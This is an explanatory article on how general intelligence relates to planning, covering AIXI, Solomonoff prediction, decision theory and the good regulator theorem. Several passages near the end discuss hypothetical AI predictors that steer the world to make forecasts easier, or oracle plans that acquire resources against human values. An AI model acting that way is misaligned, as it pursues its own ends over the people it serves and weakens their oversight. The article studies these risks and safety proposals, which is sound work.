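# Planning and prediction in general reasoning systems: why general intelligence brings the ability to plan, and how limited foresight constrains it

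## What do planning, prediction and general intelligence mean?

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing those consequences with a goal. A chess player plans when she works out how her opponent could respond to each of several moves, and a navigation app plans when it compares two routes to the airport. Control engineers, economists, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have all studied planning, often using different terms, so an action in one field may be called an input or a control in another.

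General intelligence is a looser term. It usually means competence that carries over from one kind of problem to many others, but definitions differ on whether it includes planning. If it does, a generally intelligent system can plan by definition, and no further argument is needed. How reliable its plans would be is a harder question, because no real system predicts perfectly or has unlimited computing power.

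### An agent, a key and a door

An agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a repeating cycle in which the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. This description applies regardless of what goes on inside the agent, which could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

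The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small puzzle used as a standard test for learning programs, illustrates the rest of the vocabulary. A robot on a grid has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal cell before time runs out. The robot can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object and toggle the door in front of it.

The state is a description of the world at one moment that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that the description should be minimal, and that given the state and future actions, the earlier history makes no further difference. For the robot, the state consists of its cell, the direction it faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Position and direction alone are not enough, because two robots facing the same locked door get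 different results from the same action if only one of them carries the key. With twenty free cells, four directions and two yes-or-no facts, there are at most 320 states.

An observation usually contains less information than the state. In the version of the puzzle in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent sees only a five-by-five square of cells in front of it, so it may have to search for the key first.

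An agent's world model is anything that gives the probability of each possible next state or observation for each action the agent might take. The model can be wrong, but a good one for the robot would predict that toggling the locked door opens it if the robot has the key and changes nothing otherwise. If the wheels slip one time in ten, the model should give "forward" a 0.9 probability of moving the robot to the next cell and a 0.1 probability of leaving it in place.

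A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation. The robot's goal is to reach the goal cell. Goals in this framework are usually expressed through the reward, say 1 on arrival and 0 for everything else, so picking up the key or opening the door earns nothing. According to the Farama Foundation, rewards this sparse make the puzzle hard for classical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

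So the robot needs some measure of progress other than reward, and value provides it. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there under a given policy. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives the standard definition, which, written out term by term, is

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here s is the starting state, r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after that, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows its policy. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

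Suppose the shortest route takes twelve actions, the robot picks up the key on the fifth, and γ is 0.95. If nothing goes wrong, the value of the starting state under the best policy is 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. Once the robot has the key, seven actions remain and the value has risen to 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, although the robot hasn't received any reward yet. Under a policy in which the robot never picks up the key, the value stays at zero.

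The discount factor also limits how far ahead it is worth looking. As a rule of thumb, 1/(1−γ) is the number of steps that matter, which is 20 for γ = 0.95 but only 2 for γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the goal is worth about 0.0005 from the start. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that a planner considers when it chooses an action. If the robot's planner looks five steps ahead and judges routes only by reward, every route from the start scores zero, so fetching the key scores the same as driving into a wall. Legg and Hutter point out that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Chess, for example, needs a longer horizon than the five steps that are enough for tic-tac-toe.

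### What will happen and what would happen

Someone who has watched the robot solve the puzzle a hundred times can predict fairly reliably that it will next go to the key, then to the door, then to the goal. A planner needs to predict what would happen if the robot took a given action, including one it has never taken, such as going to the door without the key.

The two kinds of prediction can differ even for the same action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. To apply the example to the robot, suppose that the key is equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer, and that a program has learned to predict from recordings of an expert who always knew which. When the program sees the expert reach for the left drawer, it should predict with certainty that the key will be found, because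 the expert's choice is evidence of where the key is.

Now let the program steer the robot itself, with no information about the drawers, and let it pick the left one. The correct probability of finding the key is 1/2. A program that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it will instead predict success with certainty, whichever drawer it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Write θ for the drawer that holds the key, a for the choice of drawer and o for the outcome. The two predictions, each summed over the possible values of θ, are

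watching: P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

acting: P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the agent imposes. The two formulas differ only in their last factor. The choice changes the probabilities of the two drawers for a watcher, but they stay at one half each for an agent choosing blindly. If the robot can see which drawer holds the key, the two formulas give the same answer, because the choice carries no extra information. In general, though, calculating the second quantity requires causal knowledge, which a record of past behaviour may not contain. A world model fit for planning has to predict the effects of actions that the agent imposes.

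### A fixed plan and a policy

With such a model, the robot can simulate different courses of action and choose the best. It can store the result in either of two forms. One is an open-loop plan, a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out without checking the results. A twelve-action plan might begin with forward, forward, turn left, forward, pick up. If the wheels slip on the second step, the robot is one cell short from then on. It turns in the wrong place, closes its gripper on nothing and cannot open the door, even if it reaches it.

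Gammelli and colleagues compare a fixed sequence of actions with a policy that reacts to observations, using the example of a robot on a grid that wind pushes off course. The fixed sequence misses the goal, while the policy still reaches it because it has an action for whichever cell the robot is in. With an exact model, full knowledge of the state and no disturbances, the best fixed sequence and the best policy would produce identical behaviour, so the difference between them comes entirely from what the planner did not foresee.

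The policy takes more computation than the plan. The plan for the key puzzle has twelve entries, while a complete policy has up to 320, and a real machine can have vastly more states. Engineers therefore often compute a path in advance and add a reactive rule that keeps the machine close to it. *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly treats open-loop and closed-loop control (acting, observing the result and choosing again) as the two ends of a spectrum of designs.

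### Three accounts of general intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In means-ends reasoning, an agent compares the present state with its goal and looks for subgoals and actions that would reduce the difference. For example, a robot that needs to get to the other side of a wall might first need to open a door, and for that it needs the key. Bostrom separates this skill from the choice of final goals, so an agent could be highly intelligent even if its final goal, such as counting grains of sand, doesn't seem sensible.

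Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would be lethally dangerous. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, defines intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting the world and steering it towards some outcomes over others. Steering covers planning, decision-making, avoiding obstacles and design. Good predictors with the same information tend to reach the same predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against, but good steerers may aim for different outcomes. Prediction and steering overlap in practice. For example, a physicist who wants better predictions has to steer by designing and running experiments.

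For Yudkowsky and Soares, such a system is general because it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. They compare a newcomer to a town who memorises the route to each shop with one who learns the map. The one who learns the map can also find her way to places she has never visited, though the other may be faster on the routes she knows. They say they have no formal definition of generality.

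Legg and Hutter do offer one. Their informal starting point, distilled from a collection of psychologists' definitions, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent, which for this purpose is just its policy: a rule that turns the history of observations, rewards and actions so far into probabilities for the next action.
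- μ is an environment, a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. The goal is implicit in μ, because μ determines when rewards arrive.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The cap on rewards keeps it between 0 and 1, so the formula needs no discount factor.
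- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.
- Υ(π), with the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent.

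The result is in effect an average score over all computable environments, with simple environments counting most. Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to decide how much each environment counts.

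By this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, has very little intelligence. It plays one fairly complex game superbly but fails at everything else, and a crude program that keeps statistics on which action earned reward after which observation would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. No one can calculate Υ exactly for a given agent, because no program computes K for every input. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and regard practical tests as approximations to it.

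Bostrom's definition includes planning, and Yudkowsky and Soares count planning as part of steering. A system that is generally intelligent in either sense can therefore plan more or less by definition, and the remaining question is how well. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for planning or prediction. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities and deliberately leave open which ones an agent needs. Two robots that earn the same rewards in every environment get the same score, even if one compares simulated futures and the other looks up each action in an enormous table.

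Legg and Hutter describe an environment in which looking ahead helps. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that maximises only its next reward always rests, apart from occasional random moves. An agent that maximises the sum of its next two rewards climbs, and gets more than five times as much reward over the first two steps. But this is only one environment, and an agent that looked up the action "climb" in a table would do equally well in it without planning. If we define general intelligence only by performance, we need a separate argument to link it to planning.

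## Why would a general reasoner be able to plan?

To plan, a system must predict what would follow from each available action, rank the predicted outcomes, and search for the action whose outcome ranks highest. The usual argument that general intelligence brings the ability to plan is that a general reasoner can already make these predictions, and the ranking and search are easy to add.

Suppose the robot in the key puzzle has time for only one attempt at the locked door. It can fetch the key or try to force the door. Its world model gives a 0.9 probability of getting the key and a 0.95 probability that the door then opens. Fetching the key therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, compared with 0.6 for forcing the door. If the robot's only goal is to open the door, it should fetch the key.

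The robot's estimates can be somewhat wrong without changing this choice. If it puts its chance of getting the key at 0.7, the key route scores 0.665, still higher than the 0.6 for forcing the door. The choice changes only when that estimate falls below about 0.63 (0.6/0.95). The estimates need to be more accurate when the alternatives have closer scores. If forcing the door worked with probability 0.85, estimating the chance of getting the key at 0.89 instead of 0.9 would make the robot choose wrongly.

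A different ranking can also change the choice, even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose the key route takes twelve actions and forcing the door takes six. With a discount factor of 0.95, the key route is worth 0.855 × 0.95¹¹, or about 0.49, and forcing the door is worth about 0.46. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 0.27 and 0.35, so the robot should force the door. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can use the same predictive ability to deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal.

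With two options the search is trivial. At the level of single movements, though, five possible actions over twelve steps make about 244 million sequences, so a practical planner needs something better than trying them all. Exhaustive search would still work in principle. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers an agent with a finite lifetime in a completely known, deterministic world. The agent has only finitely many possible behaviours, so it could evaluate them all and keep the best. Hutter finds this unremarkable, because assuming complete knowledge already makes the problem trivial. The argument that a general reasoner can plan therefore depends mostly on its ability to predict.

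### Working backwards from the goal

People rarely search by listing every sequence of movements. They notice what stands between them and the goal and look for something that would remove it. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described a program that searches in this way, the General Problem Solver or GPS. Its method, means-ends analysis, is the standard mechanical version of means-ends reasoning:

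1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Pick an operator, meaning a type of action, that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If a precondition does not hold, make it a subgoal and work on it in the same way.

In the key puzzle, the difference is that the robot is on the wrong side of the door. Driving through the doorway would remove this difference, but the door has to be open, so opening it becomes a subgoal. Toggling the door opens it only if the robot has the key, so getting the key becomes a subgoal too. To pick up the key, the robot has to be next to it, and it can simply drive there. The program can now carry out the steps in reverse order, having considered four or five operators instead of 244 million sequences. The route may start by leading away from the door, so a robot that only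 ever reduced its distance to the goal would miss it.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) still depends on predictions, which are in the descriptions of what each operator requires and changes. The person who sets up the problem has to supply these descriptions, along with a vocabulary for describing states and a test for whether the goal has been reached. So the search is general, but it relies on knowledge specific to each problem. A general reasoner in an unfamiliar place would have to learn for itself what its actions do.

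Means-ends analysis also doesn't guarantee the best route. If the list of ways to open doors puts forcing the door before using the key, the basic procedure tries force first. Choosing between routes at 0.855 and 0.6 still requires estimating their probabilities and ranking them.

### Predicting an unknown world

How could a system learn to predict a world about which it knows nothing in advance? The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave an idealised answer in the 1960s. Take a sequence of bits that some unknown process is producing, and consider every computer program that could be behind it. Give a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), much as in Legg and Hutter's measure. The probability that the sequence begins with a string x is then

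ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. This is also the probability that a general-purpose computer would print something beginning with x if coin flips determined its program. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff's method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 1 to the total weight of those that continue with a 0. Programs that got an earlier bit wrong have dropped out, and short programs dominate among those that remain.

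The method's total error is limited, even over an infinite sequence. Suppose the shortest program that produces the whole sequence is K bits long. That program contributes 2^(−K) to ξ, so ξ never falls below this number, however long the observed string becomes. But ξ is also the product of the probabilities that the method gave to each bit that occurred. Each time it gives the true bit a probability below one half, the product more than halves. This can happen fewer than K times, so if K is 1,000, the method favors the wrong bit fewer than 1,000 times over the whole sequence.

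Hutter states the result in terms of squared errors:

Σ (1 − ξ(next bit | bits so far))² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K

For K = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 347. If the process is random instead of deterministic, K is the complexity of the process, and a similar bound holds, up to a constant, for the expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. This requires only that a computer could in principle calculate the true probabilities.

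The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A million zeros followed by endless ones has a very short description, yet after a million zeros the method will be almost certain that the next bit is another zero. Even so, Hutter considers the problem of sequence prediction solved, if one ignores the amount of computation required.

### AIXI

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, combines this predictor with a planner. At each step k, it chooses the action

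aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- h is the history of actions, observations and rewards so far.
- eₖ is what the agent receives after action aₖ, namely an observation and the reward rₖ.
- m is the last step that the agent takes into account.
- ξ is Solomonoff's predictor, extended to environments that respond to actions. It gives the probability of receiving eₖ to eₘ if the agent takes the actions aₖ to aₘ.
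- Σ averages over what the agent might receive, weighted by ξ.
- max picks the best action at that point, and argmax returns the action itself.

In the formula, ξ supplies all the predictions, the sum of rewards ranks the outcomes, and the alternating max and Σ operations carry out the search. Hutter first writes the formula with the true probabilities μ, which gives the best possible behaviour in a known environment, and then replaces μ with ξ because a real agent doesn't know μ.

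In AIXI's formula, each max comes after the Σ for the previous step, so the agent chooses each later action based on what it has seen by then. The formula therefore yields a policy rather than an open-loop plan, which would fix every action in advance. If the robot has time to force the door after failing to get the key, and the extra time carries no penalty, starting with the key succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915, compared with 0.855 for a plan that fixes both steps in advance.

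An agent can use a different ranking with the same predictor. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions and proves that an optimal policy still exists. The agent also needs no separate rule for exploration. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, an action that reduces the agent's uncertainty can score well in the formula solely because it can lead to higher rewards later.

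AIXI shows that general prediction can in principle be turned into general planning by adding a ranking of outcomes and a search over actions. Hutter also expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other agent could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He gave arguments for this, but later results count against it.

### Actions the agent has never tried

Solomonoff's bound applies to predictions of what actually happens, but a planner has to compare several actions and takes only one. Hutter recognized this gap. For AIXI's choices to approach those of an agent that knows the environment, its predictions must become accurate for the actions it doesn't take as well as the ones it does.

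Suppose the robot meets similar doors every day and starts by believing it has only a 0.5 chance of getting the key. The key route then scores 0.475, so the robot forces the door. After a few hundred doors, it knows very accurately that forcing works 60% of the time, and it predicts what it sees as well as possible. But it still believes the key route is worse, because it has never tried it. A robot that plans many doors ahead has a reason to test the key route at least once, though whether that reason is strong enough depends on its initial beliefs.

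Two of Hutter's examples show how much harder acting is than predicting. In the first, the agent must find the one correct action among a large number. A predictor that repeatedly watches someone enter a 20-bit code makes roughly 20 errors before it knows the code, while an agent that has to find the code by trial may need more than a million attempts. In the second, the agent's first action sends it permanently either to "heaven", where every reward is 1, or to "hell", where every reward is 0. The agent cannot know beforehand which action leads where, so whichever it chooses, there is a possible world in which that action leads to hell. More intelligence would not help, so this is not a weakness of AIXI in particular.

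Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not learn to behave optimally in every computable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) traced this failure to the prior, meaning the weights that the agent gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. These weights depend on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Changing the language adds only a constant to the error bound for pure prediction, but there is no such guarantee for agents like AIXI.

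The main example is called a dogmatic prior. It can be built around any routine, such as doing nothing. The prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. For example, the agent might give this world a probability of 0.91 and the ordinary mixture of worlds a probability of 0.09. The best possible total reward is 1, so the agent expects at most 0.09 from departing from the routine. If it expects 0.2 from the routine, it sticks to it. Experience will never change the probabilities, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that follows the routine.

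A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. If a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the prior is built around a routine that gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while flipping a coin would earn 1/2. An agent with a horizon of one step is the exception, because it has no future reward to lose. Another prior in the same paper makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between all policies.

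These results also affect Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which uses the same kind of weights. AIXI has the highest score only if it and the measure use the same programming language. If the measure uses a different language, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a program that does nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI's one remaining guarantee was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy forever and punishes the rival once their actions first differ.

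Leike and Hutter call such a contrived language unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes it. They consider requiring that translating programs between the chosen language and some reference language add only a few bits, but that leaves the problem of how to choose the reference language. In the example with the 0.91, programs for the ordinary language need at most four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one.

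A better defence is that learning agents do well where mistakes are not permanent. An agent that maximises its expected reward eventually behaves optimally if it can see the full state, can always get back to every state, and has a horizon that keeps growing. Hutter also cites a more general result, which applies to any class of environments where a single policy's average reward approaches the optimum in all of them. An agent of AIXI's type, with a prior over just that class, then does so too. The class of all computable environments has no such policy, because in some of them a single choice leads permanently to either high or low reward.

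The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. A robot that gives some probability to the key route being good would then sometimes try it. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds bursts of deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the programming language. But Leike and Hutter note that it has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

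More recently, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, designed an agent called AIQI that predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without simulating the events in between. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that with suitable settings AIQI eventually comes as close to optimal as one likes, provided that the hypotheses it considers include the truth about its own future rewards. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee to get within less than a quarter of the best possible value in every environment. But these guarantees compare the agent with the best it can still do from its present situation, so an agent still satisfies them if its exploration has trapped it where no action earns any reward.

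A general reasoner should therefore plan best with actions it has tried, actions similar to those, and actions it can test without serious risk. For other actions, its plans rest on its prior beliefs, and its good record of prediction doesn't show whether those beliefs are right.

### Evidence and effects

As the two-drawer example showed, "the probability of an outcome given an action" can mean two things, and a planner that confuses them makes mistakes.

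Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that the standard formula for rational choice leaves open which of the two to use. The formula, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, recommends the action a that maximises

Σ Pₐ(e) u(e)

where e is an outcome, u(e) is its utility and Pₐ(e) is its probability under action a. Evidential decision theory uses P(e | a) for this probability, so that the action counts as evidence about the state of the world. Causal decision theory uses P(e | do(a)), so that only the action's effects count.

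In one of their examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands you a kitten, and you can pet it or not. Suppose 10% of people have the parasite, and 90% of them would pet the kitten, compared with 50% of everyone else. Then 17% of the people who pet it have the parasite, but only 2% of those who don't. If petting the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −20, evidential decision theory recommends leaving the kitten alone, because people who pet it are worse off on average. Causal decision theory recommends petting it, because petting is enjoyable and can't give anyone the parasite.

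The causal answer seems clearly right in this case, but not everyone prefers causal decision theory in general. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the people who do so get the million. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one.

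The dispute doesn't arise in most engineering problems. A chess program affects the game only through its moves, and the board holds no hidden information about the program. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers leave the controller out of their probability model. They treat its actions as settings that select which distribution applies, so they calculate the effects of those actions automatically. AIXI's formula treats actions the same way. The ambiguity returns when the agent is part of the world it predicts, for example when other people or programs can predict what it will do.

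### Asking a predictor for a plan

Those who link prediction to planning often argue that a system able to predict any sequence could plan without anyone writing a search algorithm. One would present the goal to the system as something that has already happened and ask which action came before it, and the system's prediction would be the plan.

Taken literally, the shortcut can give the wrong action. Suppose the records cover 1,000 attempts at the locked door, and that in 900 of them the robot forced it. About 540 of those attempts succeeded, as did about 86 of the 100 in which the robot went for the key. So if the predictor learns only that an attempt succeeded, its best guess is that the robot used force, with a probability of 86%. This is an accurate prediction, but it reflects what robots usually did, and fetching the key still works far more often. In symbols,

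P(action | success) ∝ P(success | action) × P(action)

and the last factor measures habit. The planner needs to compare the values of P(success | action) with one another, and these must describe the effects of the action, not just a correlation.

Luck causes a related problem. The Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) is a network of the type used in language models. It learns from records of states, actions and total rewards, and is then asked for actions that go with a high total. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The first is worth 5 on average and the second only 1. But every record with a total of 10 comes from the second button, so a request for 10 produces the gamble, even though the request doesn't change the odds. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a small gambling task with three actions to show that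 such methods fail even with infinite data.

Ortega and colleagues explain the error in causal terms. If drivers arrived early only on days when a certain bridge was open, then an answer to "which route preceded an early arrival?" may assume that the bridge is open today. But aiming to arrive early is the driver's own choice, so it is no evidence about the bridge. The shortcut works better when the agent can already see everything relevant, including whether the bridge is open.

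According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that this kind of prediction finds the best policy only under fairly strong conditions. Actions must have nearly certain results, the records must include expert behaviour, and each level of reward must point to a single best action. According to the survey, this kind of prediction is also weak at combining separate pieces of experience. Suppose one record shows a robot getting from the start to a key but then failing, and another shows a robot starting beside the key and reaching the goal. Methods that calculate the value of each state can join the two halves at the key, because the value of reaching the goal carries back through that state.

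We can repair the shortcut by estimating, for each available action, how probable the goal would be if the agent took it, and then choosing the action with the highest probability. This is a sound way to turn a predictor into a planner, at least if the predictor models cause and effect. But it brings back the ranking and search that the shortcut was supposed to avoid, though a few lines of code outside the predictor may be enough for both.

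*Math for AI safety* describes a more elaborate version from theoretical neuroscience. This version encodes an agent's preferences in a probability distribution by treating the outcomes it prefers as the ones it expects. The agent then both updates its beliefs and chooses its actions to reduce quantities built from surprise.

### Ability and disposition

A system that can plan may have no tendency to do so. GPS does nothing until someone gives it a goal, and a weather model predicts outcomes without ranking them as better or worse. AIXI pursues reward because its formula includes an instruction to maximise reward, and its predictor would be just as accurate without that instruction.

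*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes to use this separation for safety. Its "Scientist AI" would develop causal theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals and would only calculate answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds that people could still build an agent around such a predictor, with the goals and decisions in program code or human procedures that others can inspect. For example, in the design in *AI Safety* (2026), another program might propose a software update. The predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, and explicit rules would decide whether the update goes ahead. Such a system can plan even though the predictor on its own has no goal.

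Critics doubt that the separation achieves much. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a definition on which a "tool" and an "agent" both work out the best action, but the tool displays it and the agent carries it out. The two therefore differ only after the planning is done. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* describes a hypothetical list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the workable plans would involve acquiring resources, often in ways that conflict with human values. On this view, choosing the plan is the hard and dangerous part, and an oracle that answers "How can we cure cancer?" has already done it.

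This argument seems right for questions that ask for a plan. If people carry out whatever the system recommends, it makes little difference that the system didn't act itself. But the argument doesn't show that a predictor would pursue a goal without being asked, or that it would slant its answers to other questions to bring about some outcome.

A separate argument for that stronger claim starts from the fact that a forecast can change what it describes, as when a warning of a bank run causes one. A predictor could then lower its error by steering the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict, and training might favour predictors that do this. According to a reply in the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, the usual way of training doesn't directly reward such steering. Developers collect data while an old predictor is in use and then train a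 new one on that data. The new predictor is rewarded for matching events that have already happened, which it can't influence. Training would reward steering if it took into account how the new predictor's own answers change the world, but this is much harder to optimise.

The Scientist AI proposals aim to build in this protection deliberately. The predictor may forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change must not improve its training score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that the protection no longer applies if developers train the predictor through live interaction, with feedback from the results of its outputs. This training could produce a disposition to plan, even in a system meant only to predict.

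A system that has a goal may also not use all of its abilities to pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities for a given goal. Its tests first measured what each language model could do on separate subtasks, and then whether it used those abilities in a larger task that needed all of them. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Such results would be hard to interpret without the separate measurement of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing at a task may be pursuing the goal as well as it can.

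## Does a capable agent need a world model, and must it plan explicitly?

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. His robots sensed their surroundings, reacted, and sensed again. One robot had a layer of control for avoiding obstacles, another for wandering, and a third for heading towards distant places. It had no central map and didn't compare predicted futures.

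Programs trained without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) treat this as support for Brooks's view, but they also point to growing evidence that such programs form models implicitly during training. If so, a capable agent may need a world model even if nobody builds one into it.

### The good regulator theorem

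An early attempt to prove that a model is necessary came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, meaning anything that responds to disturbances in order to keep an outcome steady. For a heating controller, the system's state S is the weather, the regulator's action R is the heat it supplies, and together they determine the outcome Z, the room temperature. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

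H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

An optimal regulator can take different actions in the same state only if they lead to the same outcome. If a heating regulator sometimes supplied a lot of heat in cold weather and sometimes a little, with different room temperatures as a result, it could lower the entropy of the temperature by always choosing whichever one is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore loses nothing by always taking the same action in a given state. The simplest optimal regulator does this, so it follows a function R = h(S), which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators may not be models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

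The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies its input (R = S) would count as a model of the system. Richens and colleagues add that one that does the same thing in every state would count too. The proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. A controller can also achieve zero entropy without succeeding, for example by holding the room at a steady 40 degrees.

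*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every successful regulator, however complex. A regulator succeeds if, from at least some starting points, it keeps the combined system of regulator and environment in acceptable states forever. An observer can then treat each of the regulator's internal states as a belief about the environment, defined by the set of environment states that could go with it. These beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information.

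But the same theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. The belief an observer can attribute to it therefore never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the attributed model can be trivial, and that attributing one is partly the observer's choice. So we can infer little from a system's success at one task about whether it has a useful model.

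Wentworth found conditions under which the model has to be substantial. A courier who studies a town in the morning and learns in the afternoon what to deliver needs to remember only one route if the parcel and address are always the same. If any parcel could go to any address, the courier has to remember everything about the town that might affect a delivery. Wentworth proved that an optimal regulator with the smallest sufficient memory must store exactly the probabilities P(S | X), where S is the state of the town and X is what the regulator learned in the morning, if the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the town call for different actions in at least one of them.

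### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change and the agent can always get from any state to any other. This excludes a world in which the robot could permanently break its key. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

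The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are made of these in sequence, and a goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. "Get the key, open the door, reach the goal cell" has a depth of 3. Goals can also include alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should choose the repair only if that is more likely to succeed.

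The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best agent achieves it)

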